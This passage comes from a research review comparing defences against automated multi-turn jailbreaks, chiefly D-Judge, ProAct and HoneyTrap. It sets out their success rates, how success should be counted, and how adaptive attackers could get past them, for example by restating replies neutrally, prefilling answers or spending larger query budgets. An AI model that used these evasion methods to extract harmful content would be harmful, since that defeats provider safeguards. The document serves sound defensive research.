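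The attacker could probably still recognise refusals, because a rewrite that made a refusal look like agreement should fail the gate. D-Judge could still end the attack with a false top score, unless the attacker also ignored the judge until the conversation ended. Running the original attacks against D-Judge would show how much of the drop to 8.6% depends on the shared rule.

This objection applies less to the X-Teaming result, because that attack already used scores in much the same way. Its success rate still fell from 73.0% to 17.0%, though it remained the highest of the five.

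The choice of control rule does not seem to have made the rival defences look weak. Zhang and colleagues' combination of Crescendo and X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-4o more than 80% of the time when tested against each of three of these defences. In the D-Judge test, Crescendo succeeded between 61.2% and 75.5% of the time against the same three.

### Other attacks and target models

D-Judge had a smaller effect on attacks that search for a single working prompt. On AdvBench goals, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%. It removed slightly more than half of each attack's successes, compared with 77% of X-Teaming's on GPT-4o.

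A likely reason is that multi-turn attacks begin with innocent questions, so a false top score early on ends the attack before the target has produced anything harmful. PAIR and TAP prompts request the harmful content from the start, so some early ones may succeed immediately. D-Judge cannot undo such a success because it rewords the reply without changing its content.

The next table shows X-Teaming's success rate against four other target models.

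| Target model | No defence | D-Judge | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 2.6% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.4% | 7.6% | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.1% | 25.2% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.6% | 20.1% | 77% |

The proportion removed was fairly similar across very different models. The result for GPT-5.4 is based on few cases because the attack rarely succeeded even without a defence.

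D-Judge also worked well alongside Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method that trains a model so that internal states that would otherwise lead to harmful text no longer do. Across the five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B, the average success rate was 45.6% without a defence, 17.0% with Circuit Breakers, 10.7% with D-Judge and 3.0% with both.

If each defence removed the same share of successful attacks with or without the other, the combined success rate would be 4.0%. The measured rate is close to that, which suggests that the two defences stop attacks for different reasons. A provider can add D-Judge without access to the model's weights, whereas Circuit Breakers requires retraining.

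### How the rewording derails a search

D-Judge disrupts the ranking of prompts because its effect varies between replies and because the scale has a maximum. Adding the same amount to every score would not change which prompt looks best. If replies that deserve a 2 and a 3 both receive a 4, the attack discards the second one, as the toy search did after the false 6. If a reply wrongly receives the top score, the attack ends.

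Gong and colleagues separated these effects with the test mentioned earlier, in which X-Teaming continued after a top score. D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 73.0% to 17.0% when the attack stopped at a top score, and to 30.8% when it continued. About three-quarters of the reduction therefore remained when false successes could no longer end the search. The researchers suggest that the scores plateau, so the attack can no longer use them to tell which prompt is better.

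They also trained a rewriter in the opposite direction, to make replies sound less harmful. This version can hide a real success but is unlikely to make a failure look like a success. X-Teaming's success rate against it was 34.8%, close to the 30.8% in the test without early stopping. The average number of revisions rose from 7.56 to 10.44, so the attacker also had to send more queries. Together, the two tests are good evidence that misleading scores disrupt the search itself.

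Both tests may overstate how well the defence kept harmful content from the attacker. The team counted an attack as successful only if its final reply was harmful. An attack that continued after a real jailbreak, or did not detect one, could end on a harmless reply and count as a failure, even though the attacker had already received the harmful text and could find it in the log.

X-Teaming may have resisted D-Judge better than the other attacks because of how it revises prompts. It uses a language model to turn the judge's feedback into written advice, which then guides the revision. Gong and colleagues think this step partly reduces the effect of misleading scores. The advice can draw on what the target actually wrote, which D-Judge leaves largely intact.

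The team suggests alternating between the two rewriters so that an attacker can't learn to correct for a constant upward shift. Newer defences for image classifiers similarly mix the directions of their false scores. The drawback here is that the score-lowering rewriter was the weaker of the two.

### Warned judges and newer judges

An attacker who knows about D-Judge can warn the judge that replies may be reworded. The team tested this by giving X-Teaming's judge that warning and asking it to be stricter. The attack succeeded on 72.2% of goals without a defence and on 17.0% with D-Judge, the same rate as with an unwarned judge.

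Better grading instructions might help more than a warning. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a token refusal to harmful replies and found that GPT-4o mini then called 19.9% of them safe, even though its instructions already covered this trick. With a shorter rubric that told it to grade only usable content, the figure fell to 1.7%. Calling harmful replies safe is the opposite of the mistake D-Judge normally tries to cause, so the new rubric might not help as much against D-Judge.

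The scoring scale also affects how easily D-Judge can change a score. The table shows how often its rewrites passed the gate and raised the score.

| Judge | 4-point scale | 5-point scale | 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.3% | 63.6% | 62.1% |

Small changes in tone are less likely to change the score on a scale with fewer points. The four-point scale also has a separate grade for replies that sound harmful but are too vague to use, and it includes an instruction for the judge to focus on practical information. D-Judge changed scores 56.4% of the time even with StrongREJECT's detailed rubric.

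Gong and colleagues then used the four-point scale in full X-Teaming attacks, with three different models as judge.

| Judge used by the attacker | No defence | D-Judge | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 6.4% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.8% | 25.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.2% | 34.8% | 47% |

Switching the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 raised the attack success rate under D-Judge from 6.4% to 34.8%. Some of the increase may come from a better attack or a different standard of success, since the rate without a defence also rose. But the share of successes that D-Judge removed fell from 88% to 47%. Since the attacker chooses the judge, the higher rate is a better guide to how well D-Judge protects against a well-equipped attacker.

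The team tested the warning, the removal of early stopping and the newer judge separately. An attacker who used all three at once might succeed more often than in any of the separate tests.

### Undoing the rewording

The attacker can also process the reply before the judge reads it. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that tests of altered output should allow the attacker to do this, because it happens on the attacker's own computer and uses no extra queries. They studied a defence that alters a model's answers to stop competitors from training their own models on them. Deleting repetitive passages from the altered answers made them clearly more useful for training.

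The equivalent defence against D-Judge would be to have a local model restate every reply in neutral language and show the judge only the restatement. If D-Judge has preserved the meaning of a reply, its version and the original should score about the same once both are restated, because a rewording that keeps the whole meaning hides nothing from a perfect reader.

In Gong and colleagues' test, the warned judge still had to read the harsh wording and discount it. Restating the reply in neutral terms before judging would remove that wording. The score-lowering rewriter shows that a small model can soften a reply's tone while usually keeping its content, but an attacker would need a model that gave harsh and mild versions the same neutral tone. The team did not test this attack, which requires no knowledge of how they trained the rewriter.

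An attacker could instead train a judge to ignore wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) showed how sensitive safety classifiers can be to wording. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, classing that refusal as unsafe.

They then trained six classifiers to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same reply, without using any new human labels. The average rate at which a paraphrase changed the verdict fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on a standard safety test improved slightly for five classifiers and barely changed for the sixth.

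The training was less reliable for unfamiliar styles, such as legal language or pirate talk. The share of clearly safe replies with at least one changed verdict rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the 8B version of another classifier, Granite Guardian. D-Judge relies on these errors because they make safe replies look unsafe. An attacker would therefore do better to train on rewrites like D-Judge's, which the published method could be used to produce.

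D-Judge also does little against a prompt that already works. An attacker can develop prompts on an undefended model and send them to the protected one without using its replies as feedback. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is unlikely to help in this case. Soosahabi and Namsani point out that an attacker can also start a new search from such prompts, and that D-Judge could disrupt this search only if the first attempts failed.

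When a prompt works, the attacker receives the harmful content. The rewriter may make it easier to follow, because it is instructed to use direct commands and numbered steps. A provider would therefore still need to filter harmful replies. The filter should check the original reply, since the reworded one is designed to look unsafe whether or not it is.

### The cost to ordinary users

D-Judge rewords every reply, so it does not need to identify attackers. This avoids a problem with ProAct, which can misclassify a user and send them a false answer as a decoy. But every D-Judge user receives text from a rewriter trained to make replies sound more harmful.

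Gong and colleagues measured the effect with IFEval, a test of instruction following, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations from 1 to 10. They call the model in these tests GPT-4 in their paper but GPT-4o on their conference poster.

| Test | Original replies | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, average | 8.99 | 8.34 |
| MT-Bench, coding | 8.55 | 8.70 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics | 6.80 | 6.80 |
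| MT-Bench, reasoning | 9.00 | 8.05 |
| MT-Bench, humanities | 9.95 | 8.65 |
| MT-Bench, writing | 9.65 | 8.25 |
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt followed | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The average MT-Bench score fell by 0.65, with the largest losses in writing and the humanities. Gong and colleagues argue that MT-Bench may exaggerate the damage, because its grader is also a language model and D-Judge is trained to influence such models. That is possible, but human readers may also prefer an essay with its original qualifications and tone. The nearly unchanged IFEval scores don't rule this out, because a reply can meet a word limit and still sound harsh or overconfident.

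Human readers would need to compare original and reworded answers to harmless questions, especially where caution matters. For example, someone who asks about a medicine needs to know whether a side effect is possible or certain. The gate should reject a change from "This may cause drowsiness" to "This causes drowsiness", because the first does not imply the second. In the human check, however, the gate accepted about a quarter of unfaithful rewrites.

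Rewording also adds delay, because the rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and often needs more than one attempt. The team reports an average of 1.5 attempts to pass the gate in ordinary conversations and 2.5 in hostile ones. For a 300-token reply, that adds about 2.4 seconds in an ordinary conversation and 4 seconds in a hostile one, plus the time for the gate's checks. The user also can't start reading while the target model is still writing, because the gate has to compare the complete texts.

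D-Judge may also cause problems for businesses that build products on the protected model. Many run their own safety filter on the replies they receive, and D-Judge is trained to raise the scores such filters give. On replies to safety-related questions, 58.4% of its rewrites passed the gate and changed Llama Guard's verdict from safe to unsafe. The rate for everyday questions should be much lower, but a business that used Llama Guard could still block harmless answers.

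## Comparing the evidence: what counts as a successful defence

ProAct, HoneyTrap and D-Judge all have low published attack success rates, but the rates measure different things. An attack on an undefended model stops when its judge labels a response a jailbreak, so the success rate is accurate if the judge is. If a defence misleads the judge, the attack may stop without a jailbreak or keep searching after receiving one. The same defence can then look excellent or nearly useless, depending on which outcomes researchers count as successful attacks.

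### Three ways to count

- The reported rate counts a goal as a success if the attack program reports a jailbreak.
- The final-reply rate counts it if an independent grader finds that the reply at which the search stopped is harmful.
- The full-budget rate counts it if an independent grader finds any harmful reply among those the attacker could obtain with the whole query budget.

In an invented example, an attack has 100 goals and 30 queries for each. Without a defence, it finds a real jailbreak for 70 goals and reports success on exactly those, so all three rates are 70%. The provider then adds a defence that ends 60 searches early with false successes.

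| What happens | Goals | Reported | Final reply | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False success, but more queries would have found a jailbreak | 35 | Yes | No | Yes |
| False success, and more queries would have found nothing | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Real success, which the judge recognises | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget runs out after the judge misses a jailbreak | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Budget runs out with no jailbreak | 21 | No | No | No |
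| Success rate | 100 | 75% | 15% | 54% |

The defence seems to have helped the attacker slightly when measured by the reported rate. It cut successes by 79% when measured by the final-reply rate, but by only 23% when measured by the full-budget rate.

An attacker can recover some of the difference by checking the 75 reported successes, finding that 60 are false, and resuming those searches with the queries that remain. If 24 of them reach a real jailbreak before another false success stops them, the attacker has 39 jailbreaks instead of 15. The attacker might find some of the remaining 11 by checking again.

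In the first round, the attacker read five replies for each real jailbreak. Reading that many is little work for someone who wants a single answer, but it is a serious obstacle for a program that must produce thousands of results without supervision.

The final-reply rate is therefore the right measure for an attacker who trusts the program. The full-budget rate is closer to what a provider needs to know, because an attacker can keep every reply and check them all later. The reported rate does not measure harm, but the difference between it and the final-reply rate shows how often the defence led the judge to report a false success. In an extreme case, Soosahabi and Namsani's test of PAIR against decoys produced 43 reported successes and no real ones.

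To estimate the full-budget rate, researchers can turn off early stopping and grade every reply. The result is only a lower limit, since a better attack might succeed more often with the same number of queries. Gong and colleagues let X-Teaming continue after a top score, but they graded only the last reply.

### The grader and the text it reads

The independent grader is usually another model, and the choice of model can change the result more than a defence does. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automatic judges on the same 596 replies, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. The table shows the attack success rate each judge would have produced, calculated from its published error rates.

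| Grader | Success rate on the same replies |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so they probably do worse than the larger models that most defence papers use.

Gao also added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. The three general-purpose models then reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts in which they had correctly identified harm, while the HarmBench classifier reversed fewer than 1%. If one of the general-purpose models did the grading, a provider could therefore report a large fall in attack success just by adding this sentence to every reply.

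Judge error is a particular risk in tests of output perturbation, because defended replies differ in style from undefended ones. Gao recommends that researchers publish the judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample and test whether harmless additions change its verdicts.

Gong and colleagues avoid the problem by grading the target model's original reply. This works for D-Judge because the attacker receives almost the same content in other words. Grading the original would be unfair to a defence that deletes harmful details, since the attacker never sees that version, so the grader has to assess the text the attacker received.

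### The three defences side by side

| | ProAct | HoneyTrap | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A refusal by the target model, or a block by another defence | Signs of hostile intent in the conversation | None: it rewords every reply |
| What changes | A decoy replaces the refusal | Answers become vague or misleading | The wording changes and most of the meaning stays |
| Count | Probably the reported successes minus runs that ended on a decoy | Any reply in the conversation that a judge scores 4 or 5 out of 5 | The original reply at which the attack stopped |
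| Does the attacker adapt? | To the replies, but not to the defence | Apparently not, since the messages seem to be fixed in advance | To the replies, with a few separate changes aimed at the defence |
| Cost to ordinary users | False answers to harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake | Possible misleading answers, and about a fifth fewer replies per second | Harsher wording, lower scores for writing, and a delay of a few seconds |

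HoneyTrap counts an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful, so its measure resembles the full-budget rate. But the attacker sends at most ten messages and does not seem to use the replies to choose them. D-Judge reports a final-reply rate, measured against attacks that do use replies to guide their search. Comparing HoneyTrap's 6% on GPT-4 with D-Judge's average of 8.6% on GPT-4o therefore does not indicate which defence is better.

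Performance losses are just as hard to compare, because Li and colleagues published no baseline without the defence and Zhao and colleagues used a test that rarely triggered ProAct. Gong and colleagues reported a loss, but this may only be because their test was more sensitive.

### ProAct in D-Judge's test

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the main experiments on any of the three defences. The closest to a replication is a test by Gong and colleagues, who compared ProAct with D-Judge. ProAct lowered the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks from 58.3% to 42.4%, the second-best result among the ten established defences they tested.

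ProAct did much better in its own paper, where the average attack success rate fell from 59.8% to 16.9% across the 96 combinations of attack, target model and goal collection that Zhao and colleagues published. That is a 72% reduction, compared with 27% in the other paper, where the undefended average was nearly the same. The next table breaks this down by attack.

| Test and attack | No defence | ProAct | Successes removed |
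|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, PAIR | 34.4% | 0.6% | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues, TAP | 41.6% | 4.0% | 90% |
| Zhao and colleagues, DAGR | 78.2% | 20.9% | 73% |
| Zhao and colleagues, X-Teaming | 85.0% | 42.2% | 50% |
| Gong and colleagues, X-Teaming | 73.0% | 43.0% | 41% |
| Gong and colleagues, Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 43.4% | 43% |
| Gong and colleagues, Foot-In-The-Door | 24.1% | 18.5% | 23% |
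| Gong and colleagues, Crescendo | 81.8% | 72.9% | 11% |
| Gong and colleagues, ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 34.2% | 8% |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. Three of the four attacks in the ProAct paper search for a single prompt that requests the harmful content directly. Such prompts are often refused, and a refusal triggers a decoy. The later test used five multi-turn attacks, which begin with innocent questions. The average results are close on X-Teaming, the only attack in both tests.

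That agreement is partly luck, because ProAct's results against X-Teaming varied widely between target models. In the closest match to the later test, which used GPT-4.1 mini and HarmBench goals, ProAct cut X-Teaming's success rate from 77% to 13%. The later test, by Gong and colleagues, used GPT-4o and a larger set of HarmBench goals, and the share of successful attacks that ProAct prevented was about half as large. If GPT-4o refuses X-Teaming's questions less often than GPT-4.1 mini does, ProAct would have had fewer chances to act.

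The choice of judge may also matter. In ProAct's own tests, the attacker's judge was the same model that had approved the decoys. In the later test, GPT-4o was the judge, and only a score of 5 out of 5 ended an attack. A decoy that scored 4 would not have ended the attack, though it could still have misdirected the search.

Differences between versions of the defence could explain some of the rest. Gong and colleagues cite the 2025 version of ProAct, which had weaker results than the 2026 revision. They say they followed each method's original settings, but researchers who test a rival defence have less reason to tune it than its inventors do.

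The counting rule probably explains little of the difference in results. When a decoy ends an attack, the target's original reply is a refusal, so Gong and colleagues would count the attack as a failure. ProAct's paper seems to count it the same way.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that researchers designed before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines such an attacker, for its own setting, as one who knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and who refines the attack separately against each defence. HoneyTrap's "adaptive" test does not meet this standard.

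The strongest case for adaptive testing comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. For each defence, they chose a general search method that seemed likely to work, adapted it and gave it ample computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

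One of the 12 defences was Circuit Breakers, the training method that Gong and colleagues combined with D-Judge. The adapted attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every HarmBench goal they tried, whereas the existing attacks in D-Judge's test succeeded 17% of the time on average. The low success rate against the two defences together is therefore weak evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

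An attack can succeed without information about the defence. Against one of the prompt-injection defences, a search given no information about it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for a search given full information. Most of that attack's strength came from a good search with enough resources.

None of the 12 defences works by misleading the attacker's judge, so these results do not show that ProAct or D-Judge would fail as badly. But they suggest that a low success rate against existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defence robust, and can show at most that a serious attempt to break it failed. They advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to attack them too. Gong and colleagues have published D-Judge's code, so outsiders can try to break it.

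Many papers still do not test their defence against an attacker who knows how it works. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence that alters prompts according to an automatically evolved rule, acknowledges that it omitted this test and calls the omission common. It also used the same judge to develop the rule and to grade the results, so the rule may exploit that judge's mistakes.

A single adapted attack is not enough either, because it may be a poor one. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested two attacks designed for its defence, a safety check that relies on image captions. On one set of 50 requests, the better attack raised the success rate from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without the defence. Using both attacks together succeeded only 2% of the time, because the combined wording provoked refusals. If the researchers had tried only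 the combination, the defence would have looked almost unbreakable. They also read the 12 replies that the judge had counted as successes for the better attack, and found that most were code outlines with no working harmful content.

D-Judge's separate tests against adapted attackers are a start, but a fuller test would let the attacker combine changes and keep whatever worked best. The ProAct and HoneyTrap papers contain no such tests.

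### Budgets and forms of access

Researchers testing a defence also have to state how many queries the attacker may send and what the service returns. Libon and colleagues showed how much these limits matter for defences against distillation, the training of a "student" model on another model's answers. Nearly all published tests assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answer as given.

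Libon and colleagues propose that researchers specify three things:

- the query budget, or how many requests the attacker may send
- the data budget, or how many different questions the attacker has
- the interface, including whether the attacker can see token probabilities or choose how an answer begins

They then varied these limits for one defence, antidistillation sampling, which changes the model's choice of words. The attacker had 5,231 school mathematics questions. In the original test, which allowed one query per question, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the protected model's own accuracy by about 20%. When the attacker could send twice as many queries as there were questions, and deleted repetitive passages from the answers, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three weakest settings of the defence.

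Letting the attacker choose the first word of each answer added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. With larger query budgets, this neutralised the defence at every setting that left the protected model reasonably accurate. Some commercial services let users choose the first word and others have removed that option, so whether the defence works could depend on the service.

Both lessons apply to jailbreak defences. In the invented example, a false success after five queries protects the provider only if the attacker doesn't use the other 25. Jain, Hartmann and Li found success rates of 0% to 1% when they scored only the attacker's first turn in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of multi-round attacks on AI agents. A one-turn test would make almost any defence look secure.

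A decoy would be much less convincing if the service also displayed the model's reasoning and the reasoning showed that the model had decided to refuse. Token probabilities for the original reply could also reveal the hedged wording that D-Judge had removed.

Libon and colleagues also suggest a minimum query budget for the attacker. A defence that makes answers worse forces honest users to ask again, so a test should allow the attacker at least as many queries as an honest user would need. For ProAct, that would include the attempts a person makes after getting a decoy in reply to a harmless question.

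Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. By that standard, a defence that only increases the computing power an attack needs has failed, but a provider that monitors accounts may still benefit from it. Publishing success rates at several levels of computing power would serve both purposes.

### Attackers that these defences do not mislead

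A person who reads the replies does not depend on an automatic judge. Most readers would see that a string of emoji contains no instructions, and D-Judge leaves the meaning of a reply clear to them. People are also good at finding new attacks. In a contest held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together defeated every defence they faced. They collectively succeeded on all of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

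Human readers make mistakes, especially about subjects they don't know. Vague technical answers like HoneyTrap's could waste a novice's time. Even in Gao's check of 80 harmful replies, which used two trained readers, one of them twice misjudged a reply because it opened with a sentence of refusal.

If a prompt developed on another model already works on the target, it gets past both ProAct and D-Judge, because neither withholds the content of the reply when the target complies. HoneyTrap could still replace the answer if it classified the request as hostile, but it would then be acting as a filter, and its success would depend on detecting such requests.

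Finally, the attacker's judge may be accurate enough that wording doesn't mislead it. Such a judge would score a ProAct decoy as a failure, so the attacker would learn about as much from the decoy as from the refusal it replaced. D-Judge's rewording would not change the judge's scores. Current judges are not this accurate, though GPT-5.4 was much harder for D-Judge to mislead than GPT-4o. Providers can use better judges too, as Tan and colleagues did with their output filter.
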